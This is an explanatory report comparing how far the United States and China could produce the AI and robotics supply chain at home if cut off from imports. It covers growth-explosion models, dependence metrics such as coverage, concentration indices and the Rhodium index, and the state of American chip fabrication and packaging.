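# AI supply-chain self-sufficiency: the United States and China compared

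## What would a country need in order to run an AI-driven growth explosion alone?

AI supply-chain self-sufficiency is the extent to which a country can domestically produce what artificial intelligence and robots need: minerals, electricity, chips, chipmaking machines, and the data centres and factories that use them. No country produces all of these today. The United States and China each produce many of these and import the rest.

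The gap would matter most in a growth explosion, meaning economic growth that keeps accelerating because AI and robots supply the labour that builds more AI and robots. At present, a country that doubled its factories would not have enough workers to staff the new ones. Machines that could do the work would remove that limit, and growth would then depend on how fast the country could build more physical equipment. This argument assumes AI that can do all human work, which nobody has built yet, and most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

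### From ore to data centre

The chain of inputs behind AI and robots is called the stack, and a single server rack shows how long it is. NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI processors, builds its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack around 72 Rubin chips. The rack contains about a million components, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reports that the rack's suppliers work in more than 350 factories across 30 countries, and that 150 of the partner companies are in Taiwan.

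The AI supply chain starts in mines and refineries. Van de Graaf (2025), writing for the International Monetary Fund, lists silicon for chips, gallium and germanium for advanced circuitry, rare earths for cooling fans and copper for cables. One very large data-centre campus can hold nearly as much copper as a midsize mine produces in a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) adds several minor metals, including indium, tantalum and tungsten. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group, puts raw materials at the bottom of its AI stack, together with the magnets and batteries made from them, because a gap at this level spreads to the layers above and can cripple those where a country is otherwise strong.

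Chemical companies then purify the silicon, and wafer makers slice it into the thin discs that carry the chips. Chip plants also need very pure gases and light-sensitive coatings. The machines inside those plants are another layer of the supply chain. The most demanding ones do lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The older kind is called DUV. The newer kind, EUV, uses a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns.

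An AI processor is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. Usually one company designs it and another, a foundry, manufactures it. Foundries label each generation of their technology, or node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Van de Graaf notes that a single leading plant can use as much electricity as a small city, as well as vast amounts of ultrapure water. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough for it to be useful. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory with very dense connections.

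These expensive parts depend on many cheap ones. Legacy chips, made on older nodes, control power and run sensors and motors. Assemblers add circuit boards, network links and pumps, and the finished rack goes to a data centre that must keep it powered and cool. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects that within a few years AI data centres will pack the peak electricity demand of 65 households into the space of a refrigerator, and that demand can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Trade figures also show how much AI depends on goods other than chips. Waugh's analysis, summarised in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026), finds that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports through 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Only about half of these were computer hardware, and the rest were electrical equipment,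 networking, cooling and specialty materials.

Power plants also need turbines or solar panels, fuel or batteries, and transformers to connect them to the grid, all of which have their own supply chain. Order backlogs at selected transformer manufacturers grew between 2020 and 2024, according to IEA data. Goujon and colleagues regard energy supply and transmission as the core constraint on new data centres outside China.

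Robots share many of these inputs and add mechanical ones. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) break a humanoid robot down into motors, screws, bearings, torque sensors, cameras, batteries and reducers. A reducer is a precision gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to give it enough force to move a limb, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Current world production of most components could support far more than that, but current production of reducers would limit output to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year.

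### The loops that would drive growth

How much of the AI supply chain a growth explosion would use depends on which feedback loop drives it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI that finds further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and the Dutch lithography company ASML, so that each factory makes better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the plants, which increases the number of chips.

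A loop accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then has more than twice the effort behind it and arrives sooner. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range extends both above and below the threshold of one, they give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The chance rises to 75% with chip technology added and to 90% with all three loops. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so they are of little use for judging the prospects of a country that has just lost its suppliers.

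According to the paper, a software explosion would most probably begin in the United States, where most AI computing power is. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed mass production of chips would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which can expand heavy industry quickly.

The software loop would suit a country without imports because it can run on chips already in place. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it could multiply effective computing power (raw power adjusted for better algorithms) by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, more than the combined gains from better chip technology and more chip production on Earth. But a full growth explosion also requires physical output to multiply, which takes materials such as copper that software can't produce.

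*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), presented as a rough research note, describes three stages of that physical loop. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors and reorganises whole firms. Better workers might double output, better organisation might triple it, and an influx of former office workers might double it again, for a combined one-time gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robot factories run without people and build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) build things faster than large ones can.

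Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the middle stage the robot population would initially double in about a year. One of their two calculations compares the value American manufacturing adds each year with the physical capital it uses. The ratio is about one half, so manufacturing would need two years to reproduce its own capital, but they shorten this because AI would run the factories better and around the clock. The other calculation assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so repays its cost in five months. Building new factories from scratch, and in a hurry, lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and free AI labour reduces it to about one. The estimate is loose. An appendix to their note gives "a few years", and the world's actual robot stock last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar add that growth could be held back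 if some other kind of equipment proved harder to multiply than robots.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar speed with a more detailed method. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, starts from American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. If all industries grow at the same rate *g* and reinvest everything, their outputs must satisfy

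*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the inputs that production uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment and *K* the equipment that each unit of output requires. Solving for *g* gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain. After allowing for robots, computing, poorer ores and construction delays, Binder finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run at emergency intensity and nine months if they never stop. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is only partly reassuring, because both estimates rely on American capital statistics.

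The equation has no term for imports. Binder acknowledges that the derivation ignores trade, so the economy in the model can make every item its industries use. The tables are also coarse, with about 60 types of equipment, too few to separate lithography machines from other specialised machinery. When a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the bottleneck, Binder answered that they are a small share of the capital and that more spending could make up for long lead times, but conceded that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector. That possibility matters because an item with no substitute can hold up production even if it is a small share of cost. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which models the transition from today's economy, is a little more realistic because it lets existing trade continue but requires all additional production to come from domestic capacity.

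The loops differ accordingly in how much of the stack they expose.

| Loop | Time for one round | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Installed AI processors, data centres, electricity |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new techniques into plants and print a stock of chips | The same, plus chip design, foundries, memory, packaging, and research on machines and materials |
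| Chip production | Years to build a new plant | The same, plus mines, chemicals, new chipmaking machines, construction and power plants |
| Robots building robots | About a year per doubling, tentatively | Metals, magnets, motors, reducers, batteries, machine tools, legacy chips, AI processors, electricity |

### Would the larger economy pull away?

Self-sufficiency matters more if growth favours whichever country is ahead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that it might. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson instead considers growth that speeds up as output rises, because output buys more machine labour, which produces more output. The illustrative equation is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its current size *Y*.

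Suppose one economy is twice as large as another and growth accelerates in both, starting at 10% a year in the larger and 5% in the smaller. After five years the larger economy is three times the size of the other, and after eight years six times. The formula reaches infinity at year ten, and physical limits would intervene long before then, but the two economies also diverge well before year ten. Even without acceleration, a head start would matter a lot. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

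Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc of all other countries. Davidson concludes that to outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have and the United States alone might reach through a lead in AI. Davidson worries more about copying than about trade, since countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions that the leader had to pay for.

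Davidson also raises the objection that the growth equation treats output as a single quantity, whereas a real economy needs roads, solar panels, robots and EUV machines, and cannot turn a surplus of one into another. No country makes all the essential goods. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could go on producing advanced chips. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), makes the same point about AI as a whole, since one or two suppliers control several layers, with no substitute in the near term. This puts complete self-sufficiency out of reach for nearly all states. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a steep but temporary loss of output. Whether the loss would be temporary depends on which inputs are missing and how long each takes to replace, which the growth equation leaves out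 because it has only one kind of output.

### Why a stockpile does not last

Governments usually prepare for interrupted trade by holding reserves or keeping one or two domestic producers in business. Both measures work tolerably when demand is steady, but much less well when it doubles every year.

Suppose a country has 100,000 robots and doubles that number every year. Each new robot needs one imported part, and the country has a million of these parts in stock when imports stop. It builds 100,000 robots in the first year, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third, using 700,000 parts. Doubling again in the fourth year would take 800,000 parts, but only 300,000 are left. In general, a stock of *S* parts is enough for a fleet of *N* robots to double log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) times, or about 3.5 times in this example.

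Doubling the stock to two million would make it last about 4.4 doublings, so the second million adds less than a year. If the country had kept building 100,000 robots a year, each million would have lasted ten years. Redesigning the robot to need half as many parts has the same effect as doubling the stock, so it also adds only about eleven months. A reserve does give the country a few years to start making the part at home.

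Domestic capacity also has to grow with the economy. Suppose the country already has a plant that makes 100,000 of the parts a year, which is all it needs in the first year, and its need then doubles annually. Its coverage, the share of its own need that production on its soil can meet, starts at 100%. If the plant stays the same size, coverage falls to 50% in the second year, 25% in the third and 12.5% in the fourth. The supply of machines that equip the plant has to grow too, and if those come from abroad, the same arithmetic applies to them. A country with a working mine or a single modern chip plant can therefore look secure in an ordinary crisis and still be unable to sustain a growth explosion.

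### The cut-off

The test for comparing the United States and China is a complete cut-off, in which a country loses all imports of goods, parts and services at once. It keeps its installed machines, its warehouse stocks and the knowledge of the people who live there. Services are included because chip plants rely on foreign toolmakers for repairs and software as well as for machines.

A complete embargo is an extreme case. Davidson considers a sudden end to trade unlikely because it would harm everyone so much, and in most real conflicts both countries would keep some suppliers. The extreme case is still useful because it exposes every input that a country cannot make. Under a partial embargo, some of these dependencies stay hidden because a friendly country or a middleman supplies the missing inputs.

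Discussions of technological strength often conflate three things: what a country's firms own, what is made on its soil, and what it could still make if imports stopped. NVIDIA owns the design of the Vera Rubin rack, but the factories that build it are spread across 30 countries. A foreign company's plant counts as much as a domestic one toward what is made on a country's soil. The third may be much smaller than the other two, because a domestic plant that runs on foreign chemicals and spare parts would stop without them.

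## How can one measure how self-sufficient a country is?

Trade statistics describe an economy with open borders, so they do not directly show what a country could still make if it were cut off. Analysts have to infer this from related quantities, such as the country's share of world output, the foreign content of what its factories buy, or the number of firms that supply a given part. In *Horses for Courses*, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2022) developed several indicators of dependence on foreign suppliers and found that they can give qualitatively different answers to the same question. Goldberg (2023) argues that nobody can measure resilience before defining it and deciding how much of it a society wants. A complete cut-off is one possible benchmark for resilience.

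### World output and home needs

The most familiar measure is a country's share of world output. Baldwin's *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower* uses OECD data for 2020 to put China's share of manufacturing at 35% and the American share at 11%. These figures count total sales, so a part counts again when its buyer sells the product that contains it. China's share of value added, which excludes purchased inputs, is still almost twice the American share.

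World shares leave out how much the country itself needs. Coverage includes it. If the world uses a good about as fast as it makes it, then

coverage = share of world production ÷ share of world use

A small producer can therefore cover all its own needs, while the world's largest producer can fall short. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that China, for example, refines 48% of the world's copper, about five times as much as the next country. But China's factories account for more than half of world copper demand, according to Goujon and colleagues, so its refineries do not quite cover its needs. Its mines cover much less. Peru ranks third in copper mining with about 12% of world output, so China must mine less than that, or under a quarter of the copper it uses, not counting recycled metal.

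The same caution applies to manufacturing as a whole, because China is also the largest buyer of industrial inputs, as Baldwin points out in *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*. *Make or Break* (Paterson, 2025) gets closer to coverage by measuring manufacturing output beyond what a country uses at home. China's gains are even larger on this measure than on its share of world output. Surplus capacity would be useful in a growth explosion, since factories that now serve foreign customers could supply domestic ones. But an overall surplus adds together goods a country has in excess and goods it lacks.

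### Imports hidden inside other purchases

A product made at home may contain foreign parts, which may themselves contain parts from other countries. Tracing every supplier by hand is impractical. General Motors has 856 direct suppliers, and one study estimated that it has another 18,000 further down the chain. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) instead uses international input-output tables, which cover purchases between industries and between countries.

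If the matrix *A* holds these direct purchases per dollar of output, then *A*² holds what the suppliers buy, *A*³ what the suppliers' suppliers buy, and so on without end. The sum has a simple form:

*I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the final product itself. Baldwin and colleagues call the direct purchases "face value" exposure and the full sum "look-through" exposure. If an American carmaker buys a gearbox from a Canadian firm that uses Chinese gears, its face-value exposure is only to Canada, but its look-through exposure also includes China.

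In 2018 China supplied 5.1% of the manufactured inputs of American carmakers on the look-through measure, about four times the face-value figure. It was the largest foreign supplier to 16 of the 17 American manufacturing sectors, all but pharmaceuticals. For American manufacturing as a whole, Bank Underground's *Supply chain disruptions* (2023) puts the ratio of look-through to face-value dependence at 3.8 for China and more than three for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. In 2020 the United States was about three times as exposed to Chinese manufacturing as China was to American manufacturing, which Baldwin attributes to China's much greater output.

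Baldwin has since extended the American figures to 2022. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Is US Friend-Shoring in Reverse?*, which summarises the update, total foreign exposure fell from about 16% in 2008 to 13–14% in the mid-2010s. Exposure to China kept rising, reaching 2.5–3% of all manufacturing inputs, and the 2018 tariffs did not slow it.

In the 2018 data, the average US manufacturing sector got 87.7% of its manufactured inputs from domestic production on the look-through measure. This high share doesn't show that the United States could keep seven-eighths of its industry running if foreign supplies were cut off. The tables group products into broad sectors and weight them by value, so an essential part that costs very little hardly affects the total. DeLong (2025) likewise writes that large domestic shares mask "micro fragility" in specialised inputs. The tables also leave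 out how easily a buyer could switch to a substitute. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that policy should focus on individual products instead of manufacturing as a whole.

Another problem is that the measure covers only goods the country already makes. Purchased inputs account for about 75% of costs in American car manufacturing but only about 25% in electronics, the lowest of any sector. Worldwide, electronics is one of the heaviest users of purchased parts. The American figure is low because the United States makes only a narrow range of electronic goods. A country that stopped making servers would also stop importing parts for them, so it would look more self-sufficient by this measure.

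The matrix *A* also leaves out machines, because it holds only the inputs that production uses up, and national accounts treat the purchase of a lithography machine as investment. A chip plant could therefore show low exposure even if all its tools came from abroad. Binder's growth model avoids this by recording equipment in a separate matrix.

### Owners and locations

Measuring by company ownership rather than factory location makes an especially large difference for AI processors. Akimitsu puts the American firm NVIDIA's market share at about 86%. He also estimates that 92% of leading-edge processor manufacturing is in Taiwan, although that figure draws partly on a 2021 study. The United States therefore has nearly a monopoly by ownership, but very little of the manufacturing happens there.

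When a country is cut off from foreign supplies, the location of factories matters more than who owns them, because a company cannot bring in what its foreign factories make. Ownership still has some value, because the designs and many of the engineers who understand them would remain in the United States. They would help build new plants but would not replace the lost output in the meantime.

### How few suppliers there are

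Coverage describes a country, whereas concentration describes a market. It shows how many suppliers there would be to turn to if one stopped selling. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It squares each supplier's share *s* and adds the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Four equal-sized suppliers give an index of 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500, and a single supplier gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

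Akimitsu applied the index to the whole AI supply chain with data as of July 2026.

| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms together, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

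Concentration is highest in the physical inputs and lowest in the services built on them. The scores understate concentration where small suppliers are lumped together, because Akimitsu leaves their combined share out of the sum. The 8,100 for packaging, for example, is TSMC's 90% share squared.

Some rows are scored by country and others by firm. Gallium's score treats China as one supplier, regardless of how many Chinese firms produce it, while the scores for chips and cloud services are calculated by firm. Counting by country can change the result a great deal. For developers of frontier AI models, the index was around 490 by firm in 2025, but by country it has passed 5,000, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. High-bandwidth memory would also score higher by country, since two of its three makers are South Korean.

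A high score also does not show which country is vulnerable. Gallium is a weakness for the United States and an asset for China, while EUV machines are a weakness for both because ASML, which makes them, is Dutch. The index helps find chokepoints, but judging self-sufficiency also requires knowing where the supplier is.

### Why a cheap input can stop production

People often think of a monopoly as a threat to prices. Akimitsu argues that the monopolies at the bottom of the AI supply chain are dangerous for a different reason. Let *C* be the cost of making a product, *p* the price of one input and *x* the amount of it that each product needs. The input's share of cost is then

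θ = *px* / *C*

For small changes, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%, where θ is the input's share of that cost. Suppose an AI processor costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of a rare metal, so that θ is 0.001. If the metal becomes ten times as expensive, the processor costs $10,090, an increase the manufacturer would hardly notice. But if the metal is unavailable and nothing can replace it, the manufacturer can't make the processor at all.

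Gallium fits this description because it makes up a negligible part of the cost of a finished chip. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply, but Akimitsu's equation implies that chips became barely more expensive. Electricity is a partial exception. Its price matters because electricity is the largest operating cost of running an AI model, but it is a small share of the total cost once hardware is included.

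A partial shortage of an input is easier to survive when the input is a small share of the buyer's costs. A chipmaker that can absorb a tenfold price rise can afford scrap recovery or a very inefficient domestic plant, and can outbid other users for whatever supply remains. Money helps less when supply is close to zero and has to double every year, because new mines and refineries take years to build even when the price justifies them.

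### The Rhodium index

In the broadest direct comparison of the two countries, Goujon and colleagues score eight layers of the AI stack from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant).

| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.7 |
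| Connected devices | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Simple average | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Each score is based mainly on the country's share of world supply, multiplied by four, so a share of 86% becomes 3.4. Goujon and colleagues count production where it takes place if they have the data, and otherwise where the company has its headquarters. They average product scores into sublayers and then sublayers into layers, with equal weights. Some layers include other evidence. The score for industrial robots also reflects the size of the home market, and the score for AI models combines performance tests with downloads of freely available models. Chinese developers do well on downloads, which helps explain why China scores above the United States in that layer even though American companies have the most capable models.

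The index measures a country's share of the world market, not how much of its own needs it can meet. The American score of 0.1 for raw materials means about 2.5% of world supply. If the United States used 10% of world supply, it could cover a quarter of its needs, and if it used 5%, it could cover half. Without demand figures, one cannot use the score to distinguish between these cases.

The American score for cloud infrastructure should be read with even more care. Goujon and colleagues compile it from the data-centre capacity and investment of individual companies, so it reflects who owns the data centres. The processors inside them are foreign-made. If foreign supplies were cut off, the United States would keep the data centres on its soil, a real advantage for the software loop. But it could add to them only as fast as it could make chips, and its score for chipmaking is 0.7.

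Equal weights also suit a growth explosion badly, because social media platforms don't build robots and a country can copy an AI model it already stores at home without limit. Leaving out cloud services, models and applications reduces the American average to 0.4 and raises the Chinese average to 1.9. Goujon and colleagues regard China as the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole stack, though this is a judgement about its potential rather than its current position.

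### Average or weakest link

Averaging implies that strength in one layer makes up for weakness in another. That is right for substitutes. A country short of gas turbines can burn coal or install solar panels, so it makes sense to add up its sources of electricity. It is wrong for strict complements, which are useful only in combination. An AI processor without memory does nothing, and a second processor does not help. If each unit of output needs fixed amounts *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on of several inputs, and the country has quantities *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, then

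output = the smallest of *x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …

In real supply chains, as in the networks Calvo and Golub (2024) describe, each stage of production needs several essential inputs, and each input may come from several interchangeable sources. It therefore makes sense to add up the supply of each input from all its sources, then look for the scarcest input. Baldwin and colleagues note that American textile makers rely heavily on Chinese materials but could quickly switch to other exporting countries. If all imports were cut off, the textile makers would lose those alternatives too.

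The rules give quite different results when applied to the eight Rhodium layers. The middle row below uses the harmonic mean, which represents inputs that are poor substitutes for one another.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average (good substitutes) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Harmonic mean (poor substitutes) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Lowest layer (strict complements) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

China scores higher than the United States on all three measures, by about a third on the average and by a factor of six on the weakest link. The United States is weakest in raw materials and devices, and China is weakest in semiconductors. The United States scores barely better than China in semiconductors, where other G7+ countries hold most of the supply.

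One should not take the sixfold gap literally, because the weakest-link rule is very sensitive to how finely one divides the stack. Each layer's score is an average, which can hide a missing part. China's 0.6 for semiconductors includes 1.7 for chips made on older nodes, 0.3 for chipmaking equipment and 0.2 for chip materials. Within equipment, Goujon and colleagues credit the G7+ countries with 100% of lithography machines, which leaves China with zero. The US score of 0.1 for devices has the opposite problem, since it includes smartphones and drones, which a country does not need to build data centres.

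Baldwin and colleagues cite research showing that inputs are harder to substitute for one another at the level of firms and products than across the whole economy. It is therefore more defensible to use an average for broad categories such as energy, and the weakest link for specific parts and machines. Substitution also gets easier with time, since engineers can redesign a product around a missing part if they have a few years. At the level of individual machines, the United States and China both score zero on EUV lithography, so ranking the two countries depends on counting such gaps and estimating how long each would take to fill.

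## Who can design and manufacture AI processors at home?

The United States and China score almost the same for semiconductors in the Rhodium index, 0.7 and 0.6, but they have different weaknesses. American companies design the world's most powerful AI processors and depend on Taiwan to make nearly all of them. Chinese companies design weaker processors, and Chinese plants make them in much smaller numbers.

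### Designing the chip

Engineers first describe in code what a processor should do. Design software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them, then checks that the circuit works and that the foundry can print it. The foundry makes masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for the lithography machines, and runs a first batch of wafers.

American firms lead in all the work before the foundry. AMD is NVIDIA's closest rival in AI processors, and Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centres. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, share most of the design-software market with Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but grew out of an Oregon company. Goujon and colleagues call the G7+ position in design software a monopoly and list it as one of the constraints on advanced chipmaking in China.

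Two foreign companies, Siemens and Arm, supply technology used in American chip design. Designers usually use Siemens's Calibre program to check a finished layout against a foundry's rules. Arm, a British company majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank, licenses an instruction set, the basic commands that a processor understands. NVIDIA uses it in the general-purpose chips that sit beside its AI processors. Losing both companies would be a nuisance for the United States, but it would not stop design work. The software already runs on American computers, many of the people who write it live in the country, and Intel and AMD build general-purpose chips on a different instruction set that they control.

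China has more AI chip designers than its plants can serve. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, makes the Ascend line, and Cambricon is the best known of the specialist firms. SMIC is the country's largest foundry. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that a shortage of manufacturing capacity is a more immediate problem for China than its ability to design. According to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Huawei's Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original date, and the company plans a new chip every year until 2029.

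China is weaker in chip-design software than in chip design. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, covers some steps of advanced design well and others poorly, and Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had built tools for chips at 14nm and above. Most Chinese designers still use American software. In May 2025 the US government told the three big suppliers of design software to stop selling to China, but it withdrew the order in early July. The order was in force too briefly to show how long Chinese firms could manage without updates and new licences.

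Design still looks like the easiest gap for AI to close. The work consists largely of writing code, running simulations and finding mistakes, which AI systems already do well. It uses up no materials, and a country can copy a finished design or program as often as it likes. The steps that depend on a factory are slower. Design software relies on measurements of how transistors behave on a particular production line, so a Chinese developer of this software needs SMIC's data as much as it needs programmers. A first batch of wafers also takes months to pass through a plant, and if engineers then discover a mistake, they have to run another batch. AI could reduce the number of batches, but each one would still take about as long.

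The software used to program AI processors matters less in a cut-off than in the market. NVIDIA has spent almost two decades building CUDA, which most AI developers use to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and less convenient, so customers with a choice have a good reason to buy NVIDIA. A Chinese developer who could buy only Huawei's Ascend chips would have to adapt, and translating code from one system to another is the sort of task AI does cheaply.

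### What American plants make

Most of the recent progress in American chipmaking has come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, has produced chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a 4nm-class process that suits NVIDIA's Blackwell processors. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The city has an interest in the project, but TSMC's customers have acted as if the claim is true. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year and that AMD has tested its server processors there.

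The table lists the main American plants for advanced logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data. The wafer figures are the companies' plans or reported design capacities, and actual output may be lower.

| Plant | Process | Wafers a month | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 4nm class | 20,000 (2020 plan) | In volume production |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | 3nm | About 30,000 (2022 plan) | Production due in the second half of 2027 |
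| TSMC Arizona, third plant | 2nm and A16 | – | Production due by the end of the decade |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A | About 40,000 when full | In volume production since late 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2nm | – | Start planned for 2026 |

TSMC moved the start of production at its 3nm plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers pressed for an earlier date, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The new schedule has little slack. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) expected machines to start arriving between July and September 2026 and noted that qualifying a line and raising its output can take up to a year after installation. By July 2026 the arrival date had moved to the fourth quarter, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), which also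 reports that machines for the 2nm plant should follow in September 2027.

The longer-term plans are much larger. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's total commitment at $265 billion for 12 chipmaking and packaging plants. TSMC broke ground on the fifth chip plant on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date. It says only that the campus will make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month.

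Intel is the only American-owned company that makes logic chips at the leading edge, and its 18A process is a generation or more ahead of the 4nm line in Phoenix. Intel uses 18A mostly for its own PC and server processors. Intel could not make NVIDIA's existing designs unchanged, because each foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together the features on a chip can be. Moving a large processor to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design, which normally takes more than a year. Cheap AI design labour would be especially valuable for this work, since it could make an existing plant available to other chip designers.

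Samsung has two plants in Texas, an older one in Austin and a new one in Taylor. The Taylor plant's first big job is making Tesla's AI6 chip, a processor for cars and robots, under a $16.5 billion contract signed in 2025. As at TSMC's plants, the manufacturing process and many senior engineers come from abroad.

### How much of American demand could they cover?

The Phoenix plant would need to process roughly 24,000 wafers a month to match NVIDIA's recent shipments of Blackwell processors. Goujon and colleagues report that NVIDIA shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Each processor contains two very large dies, the rectangles of silicon that a foundry cuts from a wafer, and about 60 dies of that size fit on one wafer. If 70% of them work, one wafer supplies 21 processors. NVIDIA sometimes counts each die as a separate chip, and if it did so here,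 the plant would need about 12,000 wafers a month.

TSMC planned the plant for 20,000 wafers a month. If it had dropped Apple, AMD and every other customer, it could have made most or all of the silicon for NVIDIA's 2025 output. That is more than one might expect from a country with so little leading-edge manufacturing, but it holds only for 2025 demand and processors. Demand has since grown a great deal, and Google, Amazon and AMD need wafers too. NVIDIA's newer Rubin processors use a 3nm process, so the United States can't make any of their silicon until the next Phoenix plant opens. Taiwan also remains far ahead. TSMC's 2nm capacity alone, none of it yet in the United States, is on course to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

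### The flight to Taiwan

The dies on a finished wafer must still be packaged to make a processor. For a Blackwell chip, TSMC mounts the two logic dies and their memory side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS. Ordinary circuit boards can't replace this base because their wires are too coarse to carry data between memory and processor fast enough.

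TSMC does not do this packaging in the United States. In July 2026 the first GB300 processors, a version of Blackwell, came off its Arizona line and were flown to Taiwan to be packaged (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). The chips can then return to the United States to be built into servers. *美国造了个寂寞！首片美国造GB300下线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, notes that Foxconn assembles GB300 servers in Houston and that Wistron has a line in Dallas. The United States therefore has chip fabrication and server assembly but lacks the packaging step between them. James (2026) likewise finds in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that crucial packaging steps for Blackwell remain offshore.

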